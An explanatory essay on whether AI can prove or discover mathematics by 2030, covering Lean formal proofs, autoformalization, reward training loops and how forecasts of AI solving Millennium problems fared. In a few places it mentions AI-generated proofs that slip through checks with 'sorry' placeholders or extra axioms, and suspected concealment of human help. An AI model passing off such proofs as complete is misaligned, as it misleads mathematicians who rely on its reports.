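# Whether AI systems can prove or discover mathematical results by 2030

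## What it means for a machine to prove or discover a result

By December 2026 AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, meaning precisely stated questions that nobody had answered before. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it announced a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released more than 700 results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The speed surprised many people, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

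A forecast for 2030 is still useful because forecasts about AI and mathematics often combine several questions, and the events of 2026 settled only some of them. Alpöge steered the search that led to his proof, so the proof does not show what a machine can do without a mathematician. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so proving it does not show that machines can find new questions worth asking. It is also unclear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. And nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole Riemann proof, which consists of 17 million lines of computer code. Mathematicians accept it anyway, for reasons that depend on what a proof is and what a computer can check about one.

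### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof is a step-by-step argument from accepted starting points to a conclusion that must hold. Evidence, however much there is, is not proof. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it returns zero), apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian published a computer check of trillions of zeros in 2021 and found every one on the line. The hypothesis stayed open because there are infinitely many zeros.

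Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. This keeps proofs short, but checking them then depends on people. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Some errors get through, including a sign error that has forced the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release.

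A formal proof is written in a computer language so exact that a program, the proof checker, can test every step. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is the most used language and checker. To prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, the user types the claim, and Lean displays it as a goal. The user then enters an instruction called a tactic, here "use induction", and Lean replaces the goal with two simpler ones, the claim for n = 0 and the step from any number to the next. The user proves these with further tactics. When no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof against basic logical axioms. Several programmers have written their own versions of the kernel in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

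Most formal proofs build on existing definitions and theorems. Mathlib, the shared library of these for Lean, has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and much graduate mathematics, according to the mathematician Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Once a theorem is in Mathlib, anyone can use it in a new proof.

Lean checks that the conclusion follows. It does not check that the formal statement means what its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, illustrates the gap in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation it reads:

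```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and the definition omits that condition.

This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the error. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If the author had required k to be greater than 2 and also, by a typing error, less than 2, no k would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a claim that covers no cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended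 statement".

Any competent reader can spot the trouble in two lines, but research mathematics is harder to check. Buzzard points to a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. He also notes that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura reports that OpenAI's fluid-flow proof passed when community members ran their own checkers on it, while mathematicians went on debating whether it answers the original question.

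The Riemann hypothesis was a better case. Its formal statement was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof, thanks to the work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so checkers had a trusted version to compare with. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

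Lean also has smaller loopholes. An author can leave the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement to be proved. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it.

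Until recently, translating a written proof into Lean was slow work for specialists. Autoformalization uses a program to turn ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a language model translated only about 30% of competition problems correctly. Taylor and his coauthors began using language models to formalize proofs in February 2026 and had two of their own papers in Lean within a month. Later that year, Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. De Moura says this took 11 days; Buzzard had planned a five-year project for the same task.

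None of this is discovery, since people had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Autoformalization makes known mathematics certain and lets people trust new arguments they have not read, though they still have to check the statements. Taylor also uses what he calls semi-autoformalization, where a person guides the definitions and statements and the model writes the rest. He found that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check that the formal versions of his papers were right.

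### How a language model attempts a proof

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. It writes a proof one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. Recent models first generate a long stretch of trial reasoning, where they can test and drop ideas. This procedure does not guarantee truth, so a model can write a step that reads well but is false.

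When a model is connected to Lean, it proposes a tactic, Lean carries it out, and the new goals or the error message become part of the model's next input. Many of the systems that Yang and colleagues survey keep a tree of partial proofs and extend the most promising branches until one is complete. Others write a whole proof in one go.

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of feedback earlier, while developers are still building the model. The model attempts many problems, a judge scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. The results depend heavily on the judge. In the board game Go, the rules settle who won, which is why programs could become superhuman by playing against themselves. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the nonprofit that develops Lean, argued in the magazine Asterisk that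 mathematics is an exception among open-ended fields because a proof checker provides the same kind of verdict. For written proofs, the judge is a grader, meaning a person or another language model that reads the argument and may get it wrong.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action, such as running code or searching the literature, reads the result, and picks the next action. Developers can also set many agents to work on one theorem. One agent might break the theorem into lemmas, the smaller results it rests on, while others prove the lemmas or look for mistakes. Lean suits this arrangement because collaborators who use a proof checker don't need to trust each other or fully understand each other's work. Marblestone makes this point about people, and it also holds for agents.

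### Four different achievements

The easiest achievement to recognize is solving a set exercise, a question whose answer somebody already knows. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam, an American university competition. An exercise can be extremely hard, but the solver knows that a solution exists and that a person can find it in a few hours.

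A solver trying to prove a stated conjecture does not have that assurance. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. It may be false, or its proof may need ideas that nobody has had. Refuting a conjecture also counts, as OpenAI's model did with Erdős's. In both achievements, someone else poses the question, and a proof checker can settle whether the answer is right.

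A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof, but there is no such test for whether a conjecture is good. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean will certify but which interests nobody. A good conjecture is plausible, unobvious and worth the trouble of proving, and mathematicians judge that by what they call taste. Machine learning has helped here for some years, in a limited way. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes a method in which researchers train a neural network to predict one property of a mathematical object from others. If it succeeds, they look at which inputs mattered most and try to turn the pattern into a precise statement. The method produced a new relationship in knot theory, though people chose where to look and worked out what the pattern meant.

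The last achievement is building a new theory, which means creating definitions and methods that reorganize a subject and let others prove things they could not reach before. Mathematicians have tended to treat a great proof as a sign that someone has done this. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Ju and Dong likewise say the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it offers. Alpöge's proof is correct, but it is so long and rough that no one can yet say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

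Forecasts and rating scales often overlook these differences. Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of ability for theorem-proving systems, and its top level covers both solving problems beyond human reach and discovering new mathematics. Combining the two caused no difficulty in 2024, when no system was near either, but the scale would be awkward to apply today.

### Degrees of independence

A second source of confusion is how much people contributed. When an AI system works as an assistant, a person has the ideas and delegates tasks such as finding earlier papers, checking a calculation or formalizing a finished argument. Taylor's use of Lean is an example.

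A guided partner does more, supplying much of the mathematics while a person chooses directions and judges what looks promising. The Riemann proof belongs here, going by the account in Techno-Science (2026), in which Alpöge pointed the search toward certain avenues over about six weeks and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The balance shifted toward Claude, which Alpöge wrote "far outpaced me near the finish line".

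A result is autonomous if people supplied the problem and the computing power but no mathematical guidance. For example, the chronology kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, records that in May 2026 Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine problems from Erdős's collection. The term needs some care because it usually comes from the company that built the system, and people may still have picked the problems, decided how long to run the search and chosen which outputs to publish.

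A single project can also change category partway through. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work to see how it related to earlier results, and a third employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Claude chose the result, since the employee had asked for a different one, but the checking and formalizing were joint work.

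### Two yardsticks of difficulty

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each. They include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Hodge conjecture and the Poincaré conjecture are about shapes, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about the solutions of certain equations, and the Yang–Mills problem comes from the physics of elementary particles. The institute has awarded only one prize, in 2010, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned the money down. As of November 21, 2026, Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) listed announced solutions to Navier–Stokes and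 Riemann but to none of the remaining four.

To win the prize, a checked proof must also be published, wait at least two years, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's December 4 statement, carried in Greek by NewsNowGR's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*, says that its principles concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A forecast that the Riemann hypothesis would be "solved by 2030" therefore came true in November 2026 if a checked proof is enough, but it could still be unresolved when 2030 arrives if it requires the prize.

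Researchers widely test AI systems on the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions that Paul Erdős left behind. The problems suit this use because there are so many, most take only a few lines to state, and they range from nearly routine to very deep. The unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI refuted in May, was among the famous ones. Problem 1196 had stood for 60 years when a 23-year-old solved it in early 2026 with ChatGPT and Lean, using a little over 80 minutes of computing time. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, because some have defeated specialists for decades while others are open mainly because few people ever tried them. A count of solved problems doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

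## The forecasts and how they fared

Most people who predicted before autumn 2026 when AI would reach a milestone in mathematics chose a date that was too late, some by two or three years and some by decades. Their forecasts are hard to rank because they concerned different achievements. Some forecasters gave a probability for an event with written resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true, while others mentioned a year in an interview and never said what would count as reaching the milestone.

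### Dates from researchers and company heads

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, made one of the earlier forecasts in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that a machine could learn general reasoning by practising autoformalization, starting from unlabeled text with very little human help. He predicted that this "could enable the development of a human level mathematical reasoning engine" within a decade, so by about 2030. The mathematician Michael Harris quotes the prediction in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* and asks which humans Szegedy had in mind. If the standard is a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, then nearly all human mathematicians fall short of human level. Harris recalls a more definite bar from 1983, when the computer scientist Edward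 Fredkin's foundation offered $100,000 for a substantial theorem "in which the computer played a major role", provided the result was good enough to compete for a leading mathematical prize.

By the end of 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that no mathematician had proved, so on one reading Szegedy was about four years too cautious. If human level includes choosing good questions, his forecast still has four years left. Because he wrote only "could", it is hard to say what would have refuted it.

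An Olympiad gold medal was a more clearly defined target. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

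Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest on the harder problems. At the beginning of 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and later press reports suggested that it was Navier–Stokes. The superforecaster Dan Mayland recounts this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hassabis's estimate pointed to the middle of 2026, and a rival company, OpenAI, announced its Navier–Stokes solution that September.

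Some insiders made more cautious forecasts. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who run Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, guessed on a podcast in 2024 when AI would help solve a Millennium problem. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a set of notes on the conversation, gives their answers as 2028 and 2029. Both men had commercial reasons to be optimistic, but their guesses were still two or three years too late.

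Other company forecasts were too broad to score on mathematics alone. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that by 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes this alongside similar statements from other companies and says it is unclear what date they imply for solving a Millennium problem.

In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind on what AI would be able to do in 2030 if companies kept increasing the computing power they put into it. The researchers extended the trend lines on existing tests. For mathematics, these were a high-school exam with whole-number answers, the US Olympiad, which requires written proofs, and FrontierMath, a set of problems up to expert level with answers that a program can check. The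 researchers concluded that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians formalize proof sketches and serve as a research assistant. They expected productivity on these tasks to rise eventually by 10 to 20%, a figure they carried over from software engineering. They left open whether AI would produce results of its own by 2030, and reported that notable mathematicians disagreed greatly about it.

A year later Anthropic had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Epoch AI's report described the minimum that AI would be able to do, so it was not exactly wrong, but that minimum was very low, partly because of the method. A trend line of test scores can indicate when systems will get full marks, but not what they will be able to do after that. Even someone who extended the Olympiad trend perfectly would have had to guess how far full marks are from solving an open problem.

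Terence Tao's forecasts fared very differently. In 2025 he predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within the next few years AI systems would sweep through the literature and solve conjectures by the thousand, a few of them perhaps "quite high-profile". OpenAI's release of more than 700 results in October 2026 fits that description well. He also expected people to stay involved. Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao* ends with a section headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer".

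Tao was far more doubtful about the Riemann hypothesis. In mid-October 2026 he said that it needed "something beyond current AI" and "maybe 2050", as quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, paraphrases him more strongly. In that version, Tao surmises that AI companies are already trying everything they have on the problem, but that nobody should expect a solution before 2050, and that it will take people and machines working together, a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. The difference matters for judging how wrong he was, because "maybe 2050" leaves room for an earlier solution.

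Alpöge released the proof 35 days after Tao's remark. The timeline in his announcement starts on October 6 with an OpenAI result that he and Claude built on, so the work was probably already under way when Tao spoke. Tao was right that a person and a machine would do it together.

### A panel of more than 330 experts

When people collect single remarks like these after the fact, they tend to pick the embarrassing ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has a better record of what informed people expected. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a monthly survey of more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, some of whom finished in the top two percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Another 1,400 members of the public answer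 the same questions.

In the second survey the institute asked for the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For the AI's help to count as substantial, five mathematicians who specialize in the problem would have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution's authors probably could not have produced the solution without it.

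The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 20.4% for 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040 the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across the whole survey, economists and AI company staff gave similar forecasts as groups, so profession explained little of the disagreement among individuals.

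The institute also asked whether AI would saturate the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030, and 23% of the experts expected it to, compared with 6% of the public. Saturation would mean that AI can solve, by itself, a typical problem that takes a doctoral student several days. Most of the experts did not expect this by 2030, but AI systems went well beyond it in 2026.

Dan Mayland, who works with the institute on LEAP, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. In the interview, he started with the question's rules. The problem counts as solved once the Clay Mathematics Institute has declared it solved, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he put the probability for 2027 near zero.

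Next he looked for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Mayland rejected the rate of one solution in the 25 years since Clay named the problems, because the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations go back to 1822, and he estimated that the seven problems had been open for about a hundred years on average. One solution per 25 years implies a chance of roughly 18% over five years, while one solution in about 700 problem-years (seven problems, a hundred years each) implies only about 4% for the six remaining problems over the same period. The panel's median of 20% is close to the higher estimate, so it leaves almost no allowance for AI having changed anything. It is unknown whether panelists reasoned this way, and some surely started from a higher figure and lowered it to account for the Clay rules.

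Mayland was unsure what to make of benchmarks. He thought that the hardest FrontierMath questions resembled Millennium problems more than Olympiad questions did, but that the Millennium problems themselves need deep thought over very long periods. He also recalled Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines and the reverse, so a problem that had defeated people for a century might not be equally hard for a machine.

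Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland most. Mayland could not judge the mathematics, so he had to decide whether Hassabis was serious, a part of the job he describes as being "a bullshit filter, essentially". He decided to give the statement real weight. Then he imagined that his forecast had failed, asked himself why, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. He guessed that the other panelists' forecasts were lower because some had never seen the statement, or because the Clay rules had led them to lower their estimates.

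### When a solved problem counts as solved

The Clay Institute's requirements of publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance can reverse the result of a forecast. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8, 2026, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public radio. If a journal publishes the solution in mid-2027, the Clay Institute will begin to consider an award only when the waiting period ends in mid-2029. The institute took seven years after publication to reach a decision on Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay here would run to 2034.

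For AI to have solved a Millennium problem in the LEAP sense by the end of 2030, a journal has to publish one of the 2026 solutions by the end of 2028, and the institute has to act fairly quickly. It may not act quickly. Nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof, and general acceptance is one of the conditions. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize. The rules allow the institute to divide an award among several people, but Port notes that they don't mention AI. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

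Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. For the LEAP question for 2030, the two forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
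|---|---|---|
| 20% (panel median) | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If the Clay Institute recognizes a solution by the end of 2030, Mayland beats the median by 0.28. If recognition takes until 2031, the median beats him by 0.12, even though AI solved the problem in 2026 and the panel may not have seen it coming. Mayland's 40% scores better on average whenever the true chance is above 30%, but the question will resolve only once, and the outcome now depends largely on journal editors and a committee. The scoring explains why Mayland found the two-year rule satisfying. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, while a forecast of 10% from someone who missed the rule scores 0.01.

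Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, posed a differently worded question. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the date on which an AI system, working independently, settles a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. A proof that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor refute the statement would also count. These criteria omit the two-year wait but require independence, whereas the LEAP question requires only substantial help from AI. Guidance from a mathematician would therefore disqualify Alpöge's proof here but not in LEAP. OpenAI's solution seems more likely to qualify, since Port writes that mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as experts on the content.

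In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast on this question was December 2033, with a 39.3% chance of a date before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance of a date before 2030 had dropped to 26.5%, even though AI had won Olympiad gold and refuted the unit distance conjecture in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the question had only 14 forecasters at the first date and 17 at the second, so two or three people joining or leaving could shift the median by years.

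*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), an older Metaculus question, had drawn a larger group of 230 forecasters by November 2025, and they gave a 38% chance of yes. On a plain reading, the answer turned out to be yes. In November 2025, Metaculus users also expected the next solution, by people or machines, in September 2031.

Unclear wording makes even the most recent miss harder to judge. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% probability that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If Alpöge's checked proof counts, that forecast scores 0.81. But anyone who applied the Clay Institute's waiting period would have answered almost zero, so 10% suggests that at least some forecasters used a looser standard. Mayland warns that when a question is unclear, a hundred people may end up forecasting a hundred different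 questions.

### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, who held opposing views, tried to write down terms that would settle the matter. Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto known for pushing back against AI hype. Besiroglu is a cofounder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu (2025) posted the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money.

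Besiroglu wins if, in March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. The models must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use at most $100,000 of computing power per paper. Litt decides who has won.

Other users soon found gaps in the terms, and the two men filled some of them. The AI has to do new research, not just write a paper that passes for it. The $100,000 will not rise with inflation. Litt explained that the sum was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper, because the real issue between them was whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians". One lucky paper would therefore not normally be enough, since the models must be able to do it repeatedly. Litt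 allowed an exception for an extraordinary result. If an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something" before 2030, he wrote, people should expect Besiroglu to win. He did not know how he would rule if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others, though he meant to lean toward Besiroglu in unclear cases.

Litt gave odds of 3:1, so he risked three dollars for every dollar Besiroglu risked. If p is Besiroglu's chance of winning, his expected profit per dollar is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is zero when p is 25%. The bet made sense for Besiroglu only if he thought his chance was above 25%, and for Litt only if he thought it was below. Traders on Manifold put Besiroglu's chance at 63% in October 2025 (according to Besiroglu's page), 56% that December and 63% again in April 2026. At 63%, his expected profit was about $1.50 per dollar staked.

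One trader who disagreed put the probability in single digits because public models kept making serious mistakes on anything nonstandard, and an *Annals* paper needs 25 pages or more without an error. Another suspected that some company would announce success and hide how much its mathematicians had helped, since hundreds of billions of dollars were on offer for apparent advances. A third thought a win for Besiroglu would imply that much else had changed. By this trader's count, the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI company could produce as many for $4 million, or a hundred times as many for $400 million, which is small next to what such companies spend on data centers. The trader reasoned that a company able to do that would surely use the same ability to improve its AI.

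In February 2026 Litt wrote that he expected to lose, and Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* gives his explanation. He had been gradually moving his dates forward for a year, and he didn't think a few years' difference mattered much to the long-term future of research. He wrote because he realized he had misjudged "the capabilities of existing models, let alone near-future models". The mistake had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. He still doubted that models were as original as the best mathematicians, and he didn't know whether they could devise a new technique or a fruitful definition. But he no longer thought any part of mathematical research was beyond them in principle.

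Litt changed his mind because of what models could already do. This was three months before OpenAI refuted the unit distance conjecture, when AI had not yet solved any famous problem.

Litt lost a smaller bet outright. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet him at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won $200. Zvi rightly doesn't hold the loss against Litt. At even odds, the bet was a good one for anyone who put the chance of a proof below 50%, and in 2024 almost every mathematician would have put it far lower.

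### What the forecasters misjudged

The table compares forecast dates with the dates the solutions were announced. Some of the Metaculus medians may include time for publication, which would make those misses look larger than they were.

| Forecast | When made | Date given | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic's heads, a Millennium problem | 2024 | 2028 or 2029 | September 2026 | 2 or 3 years late |
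| Hassabis, a Millennium problem | early 2025 | about mid-2026 | September 2026 | a few months early |
| Metaculus, next Millennium solution | November 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 | 5 years late |
| Metaculus, Riemann | November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 | 33 years late |
| Tao, Riemann | October 2026 | "maybe 2050" | November 2026 | about 23 years late |

The skeptical side erred far more than the optimistic side. But the four late forecasts in the table went wrong for much the same reason, that AI improved faster than people expected, so they are not four independent signs of bad judgment. Some of the hits also involved luck, because when enough people write about the future, one of them is likely to name the right day. Zvi, for example, credits someone who in July 2026 posted fiction in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on November 21, the day the Lean community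 certified the proof.

Wording explains part of the gap, mostly in the LEAP figures, but not all of it, because Mayland's forecast was double the median under the same rules. No plausible publication delay explains the difference between 2026 and 2059 either.

Forecasters also misjudged which problems were hard. In November 2025 Metaculus users expected a solution to the Yang–Mills problem in May 2052, seven years before the Riemann hypothesis and twenty years before P versus NP, which they expected in September 2072. A year later the Riemann hypothesis had been resolved and Yang–Mills was still open. The users seem to have ranked the problems by how long people had failed to solve them and how famous those failures were. Mayland had noticed that this ranking might not hold for machines, which is one reason his forecast was higher than the rest of the panel's.

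The largest forecasting error was about the technology, and much of it concerned what AI could already do. Litt admitted that he had misjudged models he could already use. Tao spoke of something beyond current AI when the model that would help produce the proof probably already existed. When asked how likely the Riemann proof was within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist. People outside the companies had a further disadvantage because Alpöge worked with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. A mathematician who tested public models in October could judge them accurately and still be wrong about what was possible.

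Forecasters learned, but slowly. In November 2025, Metaculus users expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2059. In July 2026 they expected it in the 2040s, and one week before it appeared they expected it in 2035. The figures may come from differently worded questions, and Zvi notes that many users rarely update their numbers, so the true expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Still, each estimate was earlier than the last. A forecaster who can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier than this year's should move the estimate now. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in December 2024 with the same example, telling readers to imagine how they would feel if they heard that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already.

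The trader who gave Besiroglu a single-digit chance commented that models could not write 25 flawless pages without a completely different approach, and suggested one that might change the odds: "a complete integration with Lean?"

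## The case for early dates from machine-checked proof

The trader's suggestion is close to the main technical argument for early dates. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game, so a system can practise millions of times, and more computing power allows more practice. Optimists infer that building a superhuman mathematician is mostly a matter of arranging that practice and paying for enough of it, which need not take decades.

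The optimists noticed a gap in the comparison with Go early on. A Go program that plays against itself never runs out of new positions, but a mathematical system needs a supply of statements worth proving. Szegedy (2020) wrote in *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, the slides of a conference talk, that self-play will not work in mathematics until someone solves the problem of "interestingness", which is how a system should decide what to explore.

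### The training loop

A round of training begins with a large stock of formal statements, some true and some false, and nobody needs to know which. The system makes many attempts to prove each one, and the proof checker tests every finished attempt. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the reward is usually binary, so only a complete proof that passes earns it. The training program reinforces the choices that led to successful proofs and adds those proofs to the training data. In the next round, the improved model retries statements it failed to prove before.

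Szegedy's slides describe an early trial of this loop, which he and colleagues at Google ran in 2019 on library theorems for a proof checker called HOL Light. A model that learned by imitating human proofs proved 50% of the theorems. A model that started without human proofs and learned only from its own successes proved 56%, and a combination of the two methods proved 60%. People had already proved all of these theorems, so the trial didn't test open problems, but it showed that a model could learn from practice instead of human examples.

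A binary reward is exact but not very informative, because an attempt that fails at its last step earns the same zero as one that fails at its first. Szegedy's remedy was to relabel failures. A chain of valid steps that misses its target still ends at some true statement, so the training program can treat that statement as the goal. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Terence Tao co-wrote, describes a newer method that uses Lean to mark each valid tactic and the place where the attempt first failed. The model then gets credit for the valid steps in a failed proof.

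### Szegedy's source of problems

Szegedy proposed taking the practice problems from mathematics written in ordinary language, because formal libraries contain only a tiny part of known mathematics. He considered leaving ordinary language out but decided against it, because people would then have to write practice statements by hand for every new subject. A system that invented its own statements would build up a network of definitions, an "alien mathematics" that people would struggle to read.

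Reading and proving would also improve each other. Written proofs have gaps, and a system that reasons better can fill larger ones, so it can formalize more of what it reads. That gives it more to practise on, which further improves its reasoning. Szegedy therefore thought it would be easier to train one system to do both than to train a system for either task alone.

In the simplest design he considered, a translator writes several formal versions of each written statement, and a prover tries to prove or refute them all. The system keeps a version that is true but not trivially true and uses it as a new example for the translator. It would reject both of the faulty versions of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, because the prover would refute the one that admits zero and prove the one with contradictory conditions suspiciously fast.

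Szegedy saw several ways this could fail. The first translator might be too weak to get the loop started. If the test for triviality was too lax, mistranslations would enter the training data and make the translator worse with every round. The system might be overwhelmed by false statements it could never prove, or it might master one field and never move on to the next. He thought direct translation was "unlikely to work in practice" and suggested instead that a neural network turn a picture of a page into a point in an abstract space where similar statements lie close together. The system would then explore outward from theorems it had already proved until it reached statements near that point.

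Developers used the direct method he distrusted, because language models became much better at translation than he had assumed. His worry about crossing into new fields was more justified.

### Learning more than people wrote down

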